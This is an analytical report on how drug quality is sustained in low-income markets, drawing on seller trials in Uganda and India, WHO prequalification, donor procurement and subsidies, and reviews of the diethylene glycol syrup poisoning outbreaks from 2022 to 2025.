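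Quality also depends on customers talking to each other. In Klein and Leffler's basic model, a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. If news travels slowly, the firm can keep selling bad tablets to people who haven't heard, and the price needed to keep it honest rises. Klein and Leffler point out that this favors large firms, since a buyer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from the same firm.

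The seller must expect to stay in business. If everyone knew that a firm would close in ten years, it would have no reason to be honest in the tenth year, so buyers would pay only the price of a low-quality product that year. The firm would then have no reason to be honest in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so buyers would not trust it even now. An uncertain closing date does less damage but still raises the price the firm needs to stay honest. In the example with a one-in-ten chance of detection, a firm with a 20% chance of closing each year would need a price of $2.50 rather than $1.40.

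The formula also assumes the seller's output is fixed. Klein and Leffler let a cheating seller expand production, which makes cheating more tempting. They find that some price will still keep sellers honest unless the expansion is very large. At 5% interest, the cheat would have to increase output by more than 20 times what an honest firm sells.

The theory assumes no legal enforcement, but legal penalties can replace part of the premium. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* shows that even a fine too small to make fraud unprofitable on its own can lead sellers to sell good products at high prices. In the example, if a cheating seller, who has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, also had to pay a fine of $2 per course when caught, the lowest price that keeps sellers honest would fall from $1.40 to $1.20.

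### A cheaper and better seller in Uganda

*Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2022) reports a trial in Uganda that tested what happens to existing shops when an honest seller arrives. The trial focused on artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs), which WHO recommends as the first treatment for the most common type of malaria in Africa. The researchers grouped 99 villages by district and population and randomly assigned 49 to receive a new seller. In each of those villages, the charity Living Goods or its partner BRAC recruited a woman to sell genuine ACTs and other health products door to door. The charity aimed to keep her price 20% to 30% below the local one.

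Just under a year later, shoppers pretending to have a sick uncle visited the local drug shops and bought one adult dose from each of the 93 that had ACTs in stock. The researchers tested six pills from each dose with a handheld scanner, which shines a laser on a pill and compares the light that comes back with a reading from a genuine pill of the same brand. They counted every pill that didn't match as fake.

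In villages without the new seller, 37% of the shops tested had sold at least one fake pill. Her arrival reduced the share of shops selling fakes by 15 to 17 percentage points, among all shops that existed at the start. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues describe this as a fall of more than half. The shops also cut their prices by about 16%, from 8,910 Ugandan shillings to roughly 7,400, close to the charity's price of 7,000. Households at least partly noticed the better quality, and were about 20% less likely to think that the nearest shop sold fakes.

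Sick children were no more likely to receive an ACT, but those who did received 2 to 2.4 more pills, about a third more. Many families in Uganda buy less than a full dose, and the charity told its saleswomen to sell only full doses, so lower prices and greater trust don't explain the whole gain.

Some shops that stopped selling fakes may have stopped selling ACTs altogether rather than switching to genuine drugs. Shops in villages with the new seller were 7.7 percentage points more likely to have closed or dropped ACTs, but the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero. If the estimate is right, and all the shops that left had been selling fakes, their departure would explain about half of the improvement.

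### Why an honest rival made cheating harder

People who take a malaria drug often don't have malaria. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which only 38% of adults seeking malaria treatment at drug shops were infected. If half the patients in a village recover after buying from its only shop, the drugs may be fake and those patients may have recovered on their own, or the drugs may be genuine and the patients who didn't recover may have had a different illness.

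A second seller makes it easier to tell these apart. People in the same village face a similar mix of diseases, so if the charity's customers recover more often than the shop's customers, the drugs are the likely reason. In the researchers' model, a shop that sells fakes has an even chance of keeping its customers' trust if it is the only seller, but always loses that trust if it has an honest competitor. The saleswoman raised *d* in the reputation premium.

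Her low price worked in the opposite direction. Shops that matched it earned less per sale, so they had less to lose by cheating. The model predicts that a deeper discount would drive more shops out of the market and lead fewer to improve. The trial couldn't test this because it did not vary the charity's discount at random.

The genuine pills were also cheaper than the shop's, so the trial doesn't show that a safety premium can survive. It didn't test whether villagers would have bought genuine pills that cost 20% more than the shop's. It also can't show that an ordinary business would have had the same effect. In the model, a second seller who cares only about profit may sell fakes too, again leaving patients with no genuine drug for comparison.

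The prices do show that a high mark-up doesn't guarantee honesty. The charity sold ACTs to the saleswomen for about 40% less than village shops charged, and still made a small margin over its wholesale cost. Yet more than a third of the shops sold fakes. The shops probably paid more than the charity for genuine drugs, since they bought in small quantities, but an honest shop could still have earned a good profit. This suggests that the owners who cheated thought they were unlikely to be caught.

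They could also save a lot by cheating. An earlier version of *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman-Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012) cites an estimate that substandard drugs cost half to two-thirds as much to make as good ones. The $0.60 in the worked example falls in that range. Counterfeit antimalarials cost about a tenth as much to make as genuine ones. With *cL* at $0.10, the lowest honest price is $1.90 if the chance of detection is one in ten, and $5.50 if it is one in fifty.

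### Where people misunderstood malaria

Björkman-Nyqvist and colleagues also asked households how people catch malaria. Nearly everyone knew that mosquito bites can cause it, but 34% also believed that people can catch it both from an infected person and from contaminated food. Someone with these beliefs may mistake another infection for malaria, recover naturally and credit a fake drug. Consistent with this, households with these beliefs were 7.6 percentage points less likely than others in the same village to think that the nearest shop sold fakes.

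The new seller's arrival improved the shops' drugs less where these beliefs were common. In a village where the share of misinformed households was one standard deviation (15 percentage points) above average, the drugs didn't improve at all. This supports the idea that the improvement came from patients learning about quality, because it is hard to see why beliefs about mosquitoes and mangoes would matter if low prices were the whole explanation.

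The evidence here is weaker than for the main result. The researchers assigned the saleswomen at random but couldn't randomly assign households' beliefs, so villages with many misinformed households may differ in other ways. The pattern remained after they controlled for household characteristics, but it is based on 93 shops in 47 villages.

### How many of the drugs were really fake?

In the trial, 19.4% of the pills from villages without the new seller failed the scanner test. *An Evaluation of Factors Affecting Drug Quality* (Atukunda and Fitzpatrick, 2015) reached a more reassuring conclusion. It also used a handheld spectrometer, testing 879 antimalarial samples bought from 459 outlets in 44 randomly selected Ugandan parishes. It classed 17% as counterfeit but only 3.4% as substandard.

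Atukunda and Fitzpatrick don't use "counterfeit" and "substandard" as the WHO does. They call a drug counterfeit if it differs from a good sample of the same brand, and substandard if it differs and is also likely to be medically ineffective. Their 17% is therefore the figure to compare with the trial's 19.4%, and the two are close. The disagreement is mostly about what a mismatch means. The trial's scanner couldn't show whether a failed pill had no active ingredient, too little, or a problem with the other ingredients. If most mismatched pills still work, as Atukunda and Fitzpatrick's results suggest, the fall in fakes may have saved fewer patients from useless treatment than the headline figure implies.

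Results from other surveys also vary widely depending on what they count. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports a 2008 WHO survey of six African countries in which 28.5% of samples failed to meet specifications, but only 11.6% deviated enough to be likely to harm patients. In a 2009 study of three countries, 26% of the Ugandan samples failed. *Fake anti-malarials* describes laboratory tests on more than 10,000 samples from six countries, not including Uganda. Substandard ACTs were found in all six, but falsified antimalarials were found in only two.

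The dispute weakens the trial's estimate of how common fakes are more than it weakens the main comparison. The researchers used the same scanner and the same definition in both groups of villages, so a test that was too strict would have inflated the number of fakes in both. The comparison could still mislead if shops switched to brands whose pills matched their reference pills more reliably but worked no better. The charity's brand made up only 2% of the pills bought from shops in the villages where it operated, so the shops were not simply reselling its drugs.

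Atukunda and Fitzpatrick found that substandard doses usually mixed good tablets with bad ones, which makes a weak dose harder for patients to notice. The trial's results look similar, since only about half of the pills failed in shops that sold at least one fake. Atukunda and Fitzpatrick also found that the substandard drugs cost the same as good ones, and they conclude that sellers were deceiving patients rather than serving people who wanted something cheaper. A shopper who pays full price for half a dose of working tablets has paid a safety premium for nothing, rather than declined to pay one.

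### Pharmacy chains in Hyderabad

A study in Hyderabad, India, comes closer to ordinary competition because the newcomer was a company rather than a charity. For *The Market for High-Quality Medicine*, Bennett and Yin (2019) worked with MedPlus, a pharmacy chain that wanted to open shops in 18 neighbourhoods. Suitable premises became available in seven. The researchers compared these seven with the other 11 and two further neighbourhoods, before the openings and a year after. Their shoppers bought two common antibiotics, ciprofloxacin and amoxicillin, and a laboratory tested the samples.

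Drug quality at existing pharmacies improved by 5% and prices fell by 2% in neighbourhoods where the chain opened, relative to the other neighbourhoods. The effects were much larger for brands from small local manufacturers, over which pharmacies have more control. The share of these that met the Indian quality standard rose by 21%, and their prices fell by 12%. The researchers found no sign that the benefits depended on customers' income or social position.

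Bennett and Yin think the main cause was competition for customers. The chain probably affected supply too little to matter, because its seven shops bought only a small share of what the city's wholesalers sold. Customers could also judge quality to some extent, although their opinions of the markets explained only about 8% of the variation in measured quality.

The study has a weaker design than the Ugandan trial because it covered only 20 neighbourhoods and the researchers didn't choose the seven at random. Some hidden difference could have attracted both good premises and better pharmacies. A large hidden difference is less likely, though, because the two groups started with similar quality, prices and customer numbers, and the number of pharmacies grew at a similar rate in both.

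MedPlus could sell good medicine cheaply because it was large enough to buy directly from manufacturers and run its own distribution, while small pharmacies went through wholesalers. After it arrived, its competitors matched its quality but still charged more. The chain shows that a profitable seller can supply good quality without a subsidy. As in Uganda, though, the good product was also the cheap one, so the case doesn't show that customers will pay extra for quality.

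In the ciprofloxacin study by Bate and colleagues, chain pharmacies had far fewer bad samples than independent ones, but interviews by Miller and colleagues found few differences between the two kinds of pharmacy. The interviews give some reason to doubt that belonging to a chain makes a pharmacy careful in everything it does, though they don't overturn the laboratory results, because interviews can't show what is in a tablet.

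### What a legal minimum does to prices

A government can also set a minimum quality standard. In the reputation formula, this raises *cL*, the cost of the worst product a seller can get away with. If the standard raises *cL* from $0.60 to $0.80, a cheating seller saves 20 cents on each course instead of 40, and the reputation premium halves. The lowest honest price then falls from $1.40 to $1.20 if the chance of detection is one in ten, and from $3.00 to $2.00 if it is one in fifty.

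The standard has this effect only if somebody enforces it. Shapiro assumes that nobody sells anything below the legal minimum. A manufacturer who can ignore the law without being caught still saves the full 40 cents, and the honest price doesn't change.

Even a well-enforced standard leaves some buyers worse off. Those who want good tablets pay less for them, but those who would have chosen the $0.60 product must now pay $0.80 or go without. Shapiro concludes that the best standard for buyers as a group still excludes some products that people would willingly buy. His calculation adds up gains and losses in money, so a 20-cent loss counts the same for someone living on a dollar a day as for a rich patient. This makes the result a poor guide to what is fair.

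Chile tried a demanding version of such a standard by requiring generics to prove bioequivalence, meaning that they release the same amount of the drug into the bloodstream at the same speed as the original. The government introduced the requirement in stages, so Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre could compare drugs that already had to comply with those that did not yet. In *Quality Regulation and Competition* (2022), they estimate that the requirement reduced the number of products on the market by about 25% and raised the average price paid by about 10%.

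This can be consistent with Shapiro's prediction, because an average price can rise even when good products become cheaper. Suppose two buyers in three choose the $0.60 tablets and the third pays $1.40 for good ones. The average price is 87 cents. After the standard takes effect, two pay $0.80 and one pays $1.20, so the average is 93 cents. Good tablets cost 20 cents less, but the average has risen by 8% because the cheapest product is no longer sold.

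The cost of proving quality also raises prices, and Shapiro's model doesn't include it. A manufacturer pays for a bioequivalence study once, however much it sells. If a study costs $100,000, it adds 10 cents per course for a company that sells a million courses, but $10 per course for one that sells 10,000. Small manufacturers may give up even if their drugs are good, and the companies that remain then face less competition.

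Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how bad the excluded products were. If many didn't work, paying 10% more could be well worth it. In a market like East Java's, where every sample tested had the right dose and dissolved properly, the same requirement could make medicines more expensive without making them much better.

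## Do large purchasers pay for quality when patients cannot?

In Uganda and Hyderabad, the better medicine was also cheaper, so patients didn't have to pay extra for safety. Donors and governments can create the same situation by paying the price difference and refusing to buy unvetted products. International funders have done both for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, with mostly good results. Many other medicines have no such buyer, and health aid has fallen sharply since 2025.

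Large purchasers have two advantages over patients in the buyer's formula. They can pay for inspectors and laboratories, which raise *t*, the chance that a claimed difference in safety is real. And a donor that exists to save lives treats harm to any patient as its own loss, so its *s* is close to 1.

### How WHO vets a medicine

WHO began its prequalification programme in 1987 to guide vaccine purchases by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*. The programme now also covers medicines, diagnostic tests and products that control disease-carrying insects.

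According to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, a medicine's manufacturer first checks that WHO has invited applications for that type of product, then submits a dossier of evidence on how it makes the medicine and how well the medicine works. WHO screens the dossier for gaps before accepting it. WHO's *Assessment* explains that two assessors then examine the medicine's quality, with the second reviewing the first's report, and two more do the same for safety and efficacy. The assessors question the manufacturer until they are satisfied with its answers.

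Inspectors also check the factories and, where necessary, the research organisations that tested the medicine on people. If everything is in order, WHO adds the product to a public list and publishes summaries of the assessment and inspections. Each listing covers only one product from named sites.

The manufacturer must report later changes to the product and submit new data every five years. Under WHO's *Guidelines on the requalification of prequalified dossiers* (2010), inspectors return at least that often, and sooner in cases of fraud. WHO removes the products of companies that refuse to take part. It also collects samples in the field and tests them.

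WHO charges the manufacturer $27,500 for a full assessment, plus $22,000 a year once the product has been on the list for 12 months. The annual fee adds about 2 cents per course for a company that sells a million courses a year, but $2.20 for one that sells 10,000. WHO can waive the annual fee for products that make little profit.

Prequalification discourages cheating because inspections and sampling make it more likely to be caught, and a company that loses its listing can lose several of its largest customers at once. *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* (Akulayi, Alum and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of more than 1,700 malaria medicines from private sellers in Tanzania. ACTs, the recommended malaria drugs, were 25 times more likely to be of poor quality if they lacked prequalification. Careful companies are more likely to apply, which probably explains some of that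 gap.

### How the Global Fund ties money to quality

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is the largest funder of programmes against those diseases. Countries that use its grants to buy medicines for these diseases must choose products that WHO has prequalified or that a regulator with recognised high standards has authorised. These medicines must also meet the national regulator's requirements.

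The Global Fund makes an exception when only one such product, or none, is available. The country may then buy, for a limited time, a product that a panel of experts has reviewed, but an independent laboratory must test it before shipment. Countries must also test random samples of all medicines bought with the grants, at every stage from arrival in the country to delivery to patients.

In a paper for its board, the Global Fund (2023) proposed extending strict requirements to more medical devices and warned that this could reduce the number of eligible suppliers and raise prices. The Fund adopted the revised policy in November 2023, so it knowingly accepted that it might pay more for safer devices on behalf of patients who would not pay for them themselves.

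### How much more does vetted medicine cost?

There is no clean estimate of the price difference between prequalified medicines and others. Gabel and colleagues found a 2.8-fold price gap between the most strictly vetted medicines and ordinary generics, but only one of their 711 samples was prequalified. Akulayi and colleagues surveyed malaria medicines in eight African countries and found that vetted ones were mostly cheaper than others in private shops. Donors were subsidising vetted medicines in several of those countries, so these prices don't show what the medicines cost to supply.

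The price difference matters to purchasers because their budgets are fixed. *Quality of medicines in resource-limited settings* describes the temptation to buy cheaper, unvetted medicine to treat more people. Suppose a clinic has $1,000 and unvetted courses cost $1.00 each. If 21.1% are substandard, as in Gabel and colleagues' cheaper group, the clinic gets 789 good courses. Vetted courses would have to cost $1.27 or less to match that. At $2.80 each, the clinic could buy 357.

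The ethical case against the cheaper medicine is that contaminated tablets can injure patients and weak ones can leave them untreated. These harms justify paying more than $1.27, but many substandard tablets miss the standard only slightly and probably still work, so the premium worth paying is smaller. A clinic facing a price of $2.80 has a dilemma, and the best solution is to make the vetted product cheaper.

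### What buying together does

Countries can lower the price of medicines by pooling their orders. Wang and Zahur (2025), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied purchases of HIV, malaria and tuberculosis medicines and other antibiotics by 106 countries between 2007 and 2017. They compared what a country paid for the same drug when it bought directly from manufacturers and when it bought through a larger buyer. The larger buyers included UN agencies, the Global Fund's Pooled Procurement Mechanism (which negotiates for many countries at once) and national medical stores (which combine orders within a country).

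The 2024 working paper by Wang and Zahur gives the detailed estimates. Prices were about 26% lower through the Global Fund's mechanism and 21% lower through the UN. (The paper rounds these to 30% and 23% by reading changes in the logarithm of the price as percentages. The figures here use the exact conversion.)

| Buying through | Small buyers | Large buyers | Few sellers | Many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
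| Global Fund mechanism | 35% lower | 20% lower | 31% lower | 18% lower |
| UN agencies | 27% lower | 16% lower | 25% lower | 14% lower |
| National medical stores | No clear difference | 21% lower | No clear difference | 14% lower |

Small countries gained most from international pooling because they have little bargaining power of their own. Large countries could do about as well through their national stores. Bargaining seems to matter more than bulk discounts, since doubling an order cut the price by only about 2%. *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) likewise found in seven countries that central public purchasing lowers prices, but by less where there are few sellers.

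Orders through the Global Fund's mechanism were more punctual but slower. About half of all orders in the data arrived late, and using the mechanism reduced that share by 26 percentage points. But it added 105 days to delivery times, which averaged 132 days for direct purchases, because countries had to order early so that the mechanism could combine their orders. This delay makes the mechanism poorly suited to an epidemic. UN purchases were not clearly faster or more punctual than direct ones.

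Countries chose how to buy, so other differences between purchases could explain part of the saving. When Wang and Zahur used a country's choices for its other drugs to correct for this, the estimated saving from the Global Fund's mechanism fell to about 19%. All the purchases used Global Fund money, so its quality rules applied to all of them. The study therefore shows that pooling makes vetted medicine cheaper, but it does not compare the prices of vetted and unvetted medicine.

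### The malaria medicine subsidy

Pooled buying does little for patients who buy their medicine from private shops, as many people with malaria in Africa do. *Price subsidies increase the use of private sector ACTs* reports that artemisinin combination therapies (ACTs) had cost more than ten times as much in those shops as older drugs, which often no longer worked. In 2004, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine proposed subsidising ACTs at the factory gate, so that they would reach patients through the same shops as the older drugs.

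From 2010, the Global Fund used the Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria to subsidize vetted artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs). It negotiated lower prices with manufacturers and aimed to pay 95% of the remaining price. Importers paid between half a cent and 22 cents per course, according to *The Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria (AMFm)*. The packs carried a green leaf logo, which advertising promoted as a sign of quality.

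In Ghana, the adult price of subsidised artemisinin combination therapy fell from about $7 to $0.75 and availability rose from 31% to 83%, according to early assessments cited in *Changes in the availability and affordability of subsidised artemisinin combination therapy*. The independent evaluation covered eight pilots in seven countries. *The affordable medicines facility-malaria* (Talisuna, Adibaku and colleagues, 2012) reports that five pilots clearly met the availability target, five the price target and four the market share target. Many of its authors worked for malaria programmes in the pilot countries and wanted the subsidy to continue. The evaluation compared conditions before and after the subsidy, without a control group, but a price drop as large as Ghana's is unlikely to be a coincidence.

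Even then, many patients kept buying the old drugs. *What happened to anti-malarial markets after the Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria pilot?* (Akulayi, Alum and colleagues, 2017) found that in 2014 and 2015 vetted ACTs still cost two to three times as much as the most popular older drug in four of the five countries studied. The vetted ACTs' market share ranged from 7% in Madagascar to 48% in Kenya.

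### When the subsidy is too small

A donor can subsidise medicines in two ways. A purchase subsidy lowers what a shop pays for stock from a certified supplier. A sales subsidy, such as a voucher, pays the shop for each course it sells, usually whether or not the medicine is certified. An earlier paper, *Subsidizing the Distribution Channel*, modelled this choice and found that donors should subsidise only purchases. *From Black to Gray* (Ding, Freeman and Zorc, 2026) added uncertified suppliers, who may sell genuine drugs, counterfeits or a mixture, and found that the best choice depends on the donor's budget.

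Suppose a certified course of medicine costs a shop $1.00 and an uncertified one costs $0.60. A 50-cent subsidy on certified courses makes them cheaper, so even a shop that cares only about cost will switch. A 20-cent subsidy only lowers the certified price to $0.80, so that shop will keep buying uncertified courses. A 20-cent voucher that also covers uncertified courses would let the shop lower its price and treat more people. This may save lives if nine in ten uncertified courses are genuine, but if most are fake, the donor is paying to spread them and would do better to offer nothing.

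In the researchers' model, too, purchase subsidies work best when the donor has enough money, and they can drive out counterfeits completely. *From Black to Grey*, a summary from the lead author's university, NTU, advises donors with small budgets to concentrate them in fewer places. It also reports that money for tracing medicines through the supply chain would often do more good if spent on larger subsidies. Fines for buying from uncertified suppliers also have a drawback, because shops that keep doing so may sell less medicine.

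The researchers calibrated the model with data from Mozambique, but nobody has tested its recommendations in a field trial. The recommendations also depend on how many uncertified drugs are bad, which donors often don't know. NTU's *Fake Malaria Drugs Are Complicating the Fight Against a Preventable Killer* (2026) states that about one in five ACTs sold privately in Kenya is fake or substandard. That figure resembles the 20% market share that Akulayi and colleagues found for ACTs without international approval, many of which may be good. If NTU's figure is actually the share of unapproved ACTs, it greatly overstates the number of bad drugs, and small sales subsidies would look better than NTU's summary suggests.

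### How testing changed the market for rapid malaria tests

A rapid malaria test is a small strip that detects parasite proteins in a drop of blood. A health worker who gets a negative result can't easily tell whether the patient doesn't have malaria or the test is bad. Manufacturers were selling dozens of brands by 2008, when WHO and its partners began comparing them in the laboratory.

Jane Cunningham and colleagues describe how the programme tested each brand in *A review of the WHO malaria rapid diagnostic test product testing programme* (2019). The laboratories used many samples of infected blood, diluted to a low concentration of 200 parasites per microlitre. A sample counted as detected only if every strip used on it, from two production lots, gave a positive result. To meet WHO's criteria, a brand had to detect at least 75% of these samples, give false positives on fewer than 10%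 of uninfected samples and produce fewer than 5% invalid results.

A brand can fail the first criterion even if each strip has a 90% chance of detecting the parasite. If the laboratory uses four strips per sample, all four detect it only 66% of the time, which is too low to pass. At 95% per strip, all four detect it 81% of the time, and the brand passes.

WHO published the results by brand and recommended that purchasers buy only tests that met the criteria. In the first round, 11 of 41 products (27%) met them. In the eighth, which ended in 2018, 27 of 34 (79%) did, so purchasers had far more good tests to choose from. The rise doesn't mean that every manufacturer improved, because some weak brands left the market. Products that manufacturers chose to resubmit had improved significantly, while those that WHO required them to resubmit had not, probably because companies volunteered mainly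 when they had a better product to show.

A few large buyers would buy only if the results were good, and a public comparison let smaller buyers follow them. This did not require any patient to pay more.

### Tenders that go to the lowest bidder

Governments often buy medicines by inviting bids and choosing the cheapest. If they don't check quality, this can be worse than an ordinary market. Suppose a good course of treatment costs $1.00 to make and a weak one costs $0.60. A cheat who bids $0.99 wins the government's whole order, whereas in a shop an honest seller would keep the customers willing to pay more.

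Testing can solve this even if the ministry still buys at the lowest price. If it refuses to pay for weak deliveries and catches more than about four in ten, a cheating supplier that charges 99 cents loses money on average. The Global Fund similarly requires vetting before suppliers compete on price. Cheap public medicine can also be good where national oversight works. In East Java, the free medicines from public clinics passed every test.

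Public buyers don't always insist on vetted products. In Zambia, Akulayi and colleagues found artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs) without international approval in 85% of the public outlets that stocked malaria medicines. They made up 32% of the public market, compared with 8% of the private market.

### Medicines without a donor

Most of the medicines that Gabel and colleagues tested were for conditions such as bacterial infections, diabetes and high blood pressure, which helps explain why they found only one prequalified sample. Under a policy it has since replaced, even the Global Fund (2010) required medicines outside its three diseases to meet only national standards. Buyers who want vetted products may also struggle to get them. *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme* found that small and medium-sized charities had difficulty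 negotiating with suppliers.

Buyers in these markets can pay very high prices without getting safer medicines. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that some countries pay 20 to 30 times an international reference price for basic generics such as paracetamol. In an article reposted by TB Online, two of its researchers, Rachel Silverman and Amanda Glassman, blame weak quality control and a lack of competition. Patients who don't trust unfamiliar generics choose well-known brands, so they already pay extra for safety, but they are mostly paying for the brand name. Unbranded generics make up only 5% of the medicines used in many of the poorest countries.

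National laws can also keep out good suppliers. The Center for Global Development gives the example of Uganda's "Buy Uganda Build Uganda" policy, which limits competition by requiring public buyers to purchase locally made products.

### What happens when donor money falls

The malaria subsidy shows what may happen when donors withdraw. After the pilot, the Global Fund let countries set their own subsidy levels, and Kenya cut its subsidy from 95% to 70% in 2013. For an ACT with a factory price of $1.00, that raises the importer's cost from 5 cents to 30 cents. The Fund also negotiated prices about 30% lower, which would reduce the cost to about 21 cents, still four times the original. Prices in Kenya's shops rose, and vetted ACTs lost market share.

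NTU's summary of the subsidy model attributes Kenya's decline to the subsidy cut, but the other countries don't fit this explanation as well. Vetted ACTs kept their market share in Uganda even though it reduced its adult subsidy to 50% in 2014 before raising it to 70%. Madagascar kept the full 95% subsidy, but the market share of vetted ACTs collapsed there. The subsidy level therefore isn't the only thing that matters. Akulayi and colleagues note that countries also differed in how much they advertised the medicines and trained sellers.

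The recent cuts are much larger. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in *Financing Global Health 2025* that health aid fell from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025. At a summit in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion to the Global Fund, which had asked for $18 billion. The US government's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) promised to keep paying for medicines and tests through the 2026 financial year, then gradually shift the cost to recipient governments.

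These figures measure lost funding, not changes in the quality of medicines. The risk is that governments buying with their own money will no longer have to follow donors' quality rules, just when they have the most reason to choose the cheapest bid. They can still consult WHO's list of prequalified products for free. But Wang and Zahur estimate that pooled buying saves small buyers 35%, so a small country that also leaves the pool and buys directly could pay about 50% more for the same vetted medicine.

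## How does harm from bad medicines and devices come to light?

A seller who lets quality fall risks his business only if somebody finds out, and with medicines the first evidence is often a sick patient. Some failures cause a cluster of unusual injuries that doctors notice within weeks. A medicine that is too weak is harder to notice because, when it fails, the patient just seems to have a severe illness, so researchers have to estimate the deaths with models. Weak medicines can also harm people who never took them, by breeding resistant bacteria.

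### Antifreeze in children's syrup

Liquid medicines need a solvent to dissolve the drug, usually propylene glycol or glycerin. Some suppliers have substituted ethylene glycol or diethylene glycol, which are cheaper and are used in antifreeze and brake fluid. The body turns diethylene glycol into an acid that destroys kidney cells. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports at least 15 major poisoning outbreaks since 1937, when a contaminated medicine killed 107 people in the United States. When a child is poisoned, people often mistake the early symptoms for the original illness and keep giving the medicine.

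*Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs an outbreak in The Gambia from hospital records and interviews. The contaminated syrups, made by the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals, entered the country on 21 June 2022. On 26 July, a children's kidney specialist at the only teaching hospital warned the health ministry that an unusual number of small children had stopped producing urine. The Gambia didn't routinely collect figures on kidney injury, so the ministry had to rely on the specialist's judgement that this was abnormal.

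Doctors first suspected the floods, according to Gainako's *Minister of Health's Statement at the National Assembly Extraordinary Session* (2022). Floodwater had submerged latrines and wells, and some samples contained *E. coli*, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure. But the doctors also considered the children's medicines, because the specialist had experience from Nigeria and they knew of poisonings in other countries. The Gambia had no full drug-testing laboratory, so it sent samples to Senegal, Ghana and Switzerland.

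The ministry told the public to stop using paracetamol syrup on 7 September and promethazine syrup on 16 September, before it had laboratory confirmation. Critics said it had too little evidence. It started with paracetamol because about 80% of the sick children had taken it, though parents commonly give paracetamol for fever. The Swiss laboratory found the poisons in four other syrups, including promethazine. By 29 September, 66 of the 78 children with suspected cases had died. WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October, 71 days after the specialist's warning and 106 days after the syrups arrived.

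Health workers then went from house to house and, by late October, had recovered 42,173 of the 50,000 contaminated bottles. That left 7,827 bottles unaccounted for, far more than the 82 patients doctors had diagnosed. Some of those bottles were probably never opened, but other children may have drunk the syrup and recovered or died without being diagnosed.

Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues later compared 63 of the sick children with 258 healthy ones from the same neighbourhoods (*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*, 2025). Of the sick children, 59% had taken at least one of the four syrups, compared with 6% of the healthy ones. Only 10% of the sick children lived in flooded areas, compared with 23% of the healthy ones, which counts against the flood theory. The interviews took place in December, after months of publicity, so parents of sick children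 may have been more likely to remember the syrups. The paper's adjusted estimate, that the syrups raised the odds of kidney injury by a factor of 1.76, is also hard to reconcile with its raw figures, which imply a factor of about 22. But the laboratory results make it very likely that the syrups caused the injuries.

The Wire, citing a Gambian task force's findings, reported that the importer had relied on a certificate from the Indian regulator. The importer had not checked Maiden's record, although two Indian states had publicly flagged substandard Maiden products. The Gambian government dismissed the two heads of its medicines regulator and permanently revoked the importer's licence. Maiden denied wrongdoing, and an Indian government committee cleared it. In July 2026, the families' court case in The Gambia was still awaiting judgment. allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reports that the country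 opened its own food and drug laboratory in June 2026.

### Indonesia, Uzbekistan and India

Indonesian doctors saw a growing number of children with kidney failure from late August 2022, according to MyJoyOnline. On 18 October, the health ministry asked hospitals to collect the medicines these children had taken and told pharmacies to stop selling syrups. The Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Health Ministry Urges Parents to Remain Vigilant of Acute Kidney Failure* reports 206 cases in 20 provinces by that date. The Gambian health minister said his country's alert had led Indonesia to the cause, and that Indonesian officials had consulted his team.

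The government later narrowed its ban to about 100 products found in the sick children's homes, according to BBC's *Indonesia syrup deaths*. On 2 November, WHO warned about eight products from four companies. Deaths had reached 195 by 7 November, according to The Jakarta Post's *Child deaths blamed on syrup medicines rise to 195 in Indonesia* (2022), and eventually rose to 204.

Reuters' *Court papers* (2023) traces one of the contaminated syrups to a shortage of propylene glycol in 2021. A small supplier of soap ingredients filled drums with industrial ethylene glycol, which costs less than half as much, and put a well-known chemical company's logo on them. A distributor certified several batches for medical use without testing them, and the drugmaker Afi Farma used the chemical in 70 batches of cough syrup. Police later found up to 99% ethylene glycol in the ingredient, compared with WHO's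 limit of 0.1%. The Indonesian regulator had approved Afi Farma's product without a test for ethylene glycol, and developed its own testing method only in October 2022, after children had started dying.

Courts sentenced four Afi Farma officials to two years in prison and four people from the suppliers to ten years, as Nation Thailand reports. Afi Farma denied knowingly selling poisonous medicine. In a separate case, a court ordered two companies to pay each family up to 60 million rupiah ($3,850), according to Reuters' *Indonesia court finds drugmakers at fault over toxic cough syrup, awards parents* (2024).

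*Sudden Spurt in Pediatric Patients with AKI in Uzbekistan* (2023), by kidney doctors Murtalibova, Sethi and colleagues, describes the outbreak of acute kidney injury, in which children produced little or no urine and became confused or drowsy. Uzbekistan's health ministry announced the first deaths in December 2022 and linked them to a syrup from Marion Biotech, another Indian company. WHO issued its alert two weeks later. Prosecutors eventually counted 68 deaths and alleged that the importer had bribed officials to skip mandatory tests. In 2024, a court convicted 23 people and sentenced one to 20 years in prison.

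The Indian outbreak began in the state of Madhya Pradesh around the start of September 2025. Early tests on several medicines found no poison. In early October, Madhya Pradesh asked the authorities in Tamil Nadu, where the cough syrup Coldrif was made, to take samples from the factory. Their laboratory found that Coldrif was nearly half diethylene glycol. Several states banned the syrup within days, and WHO issued an alert on 13 October.

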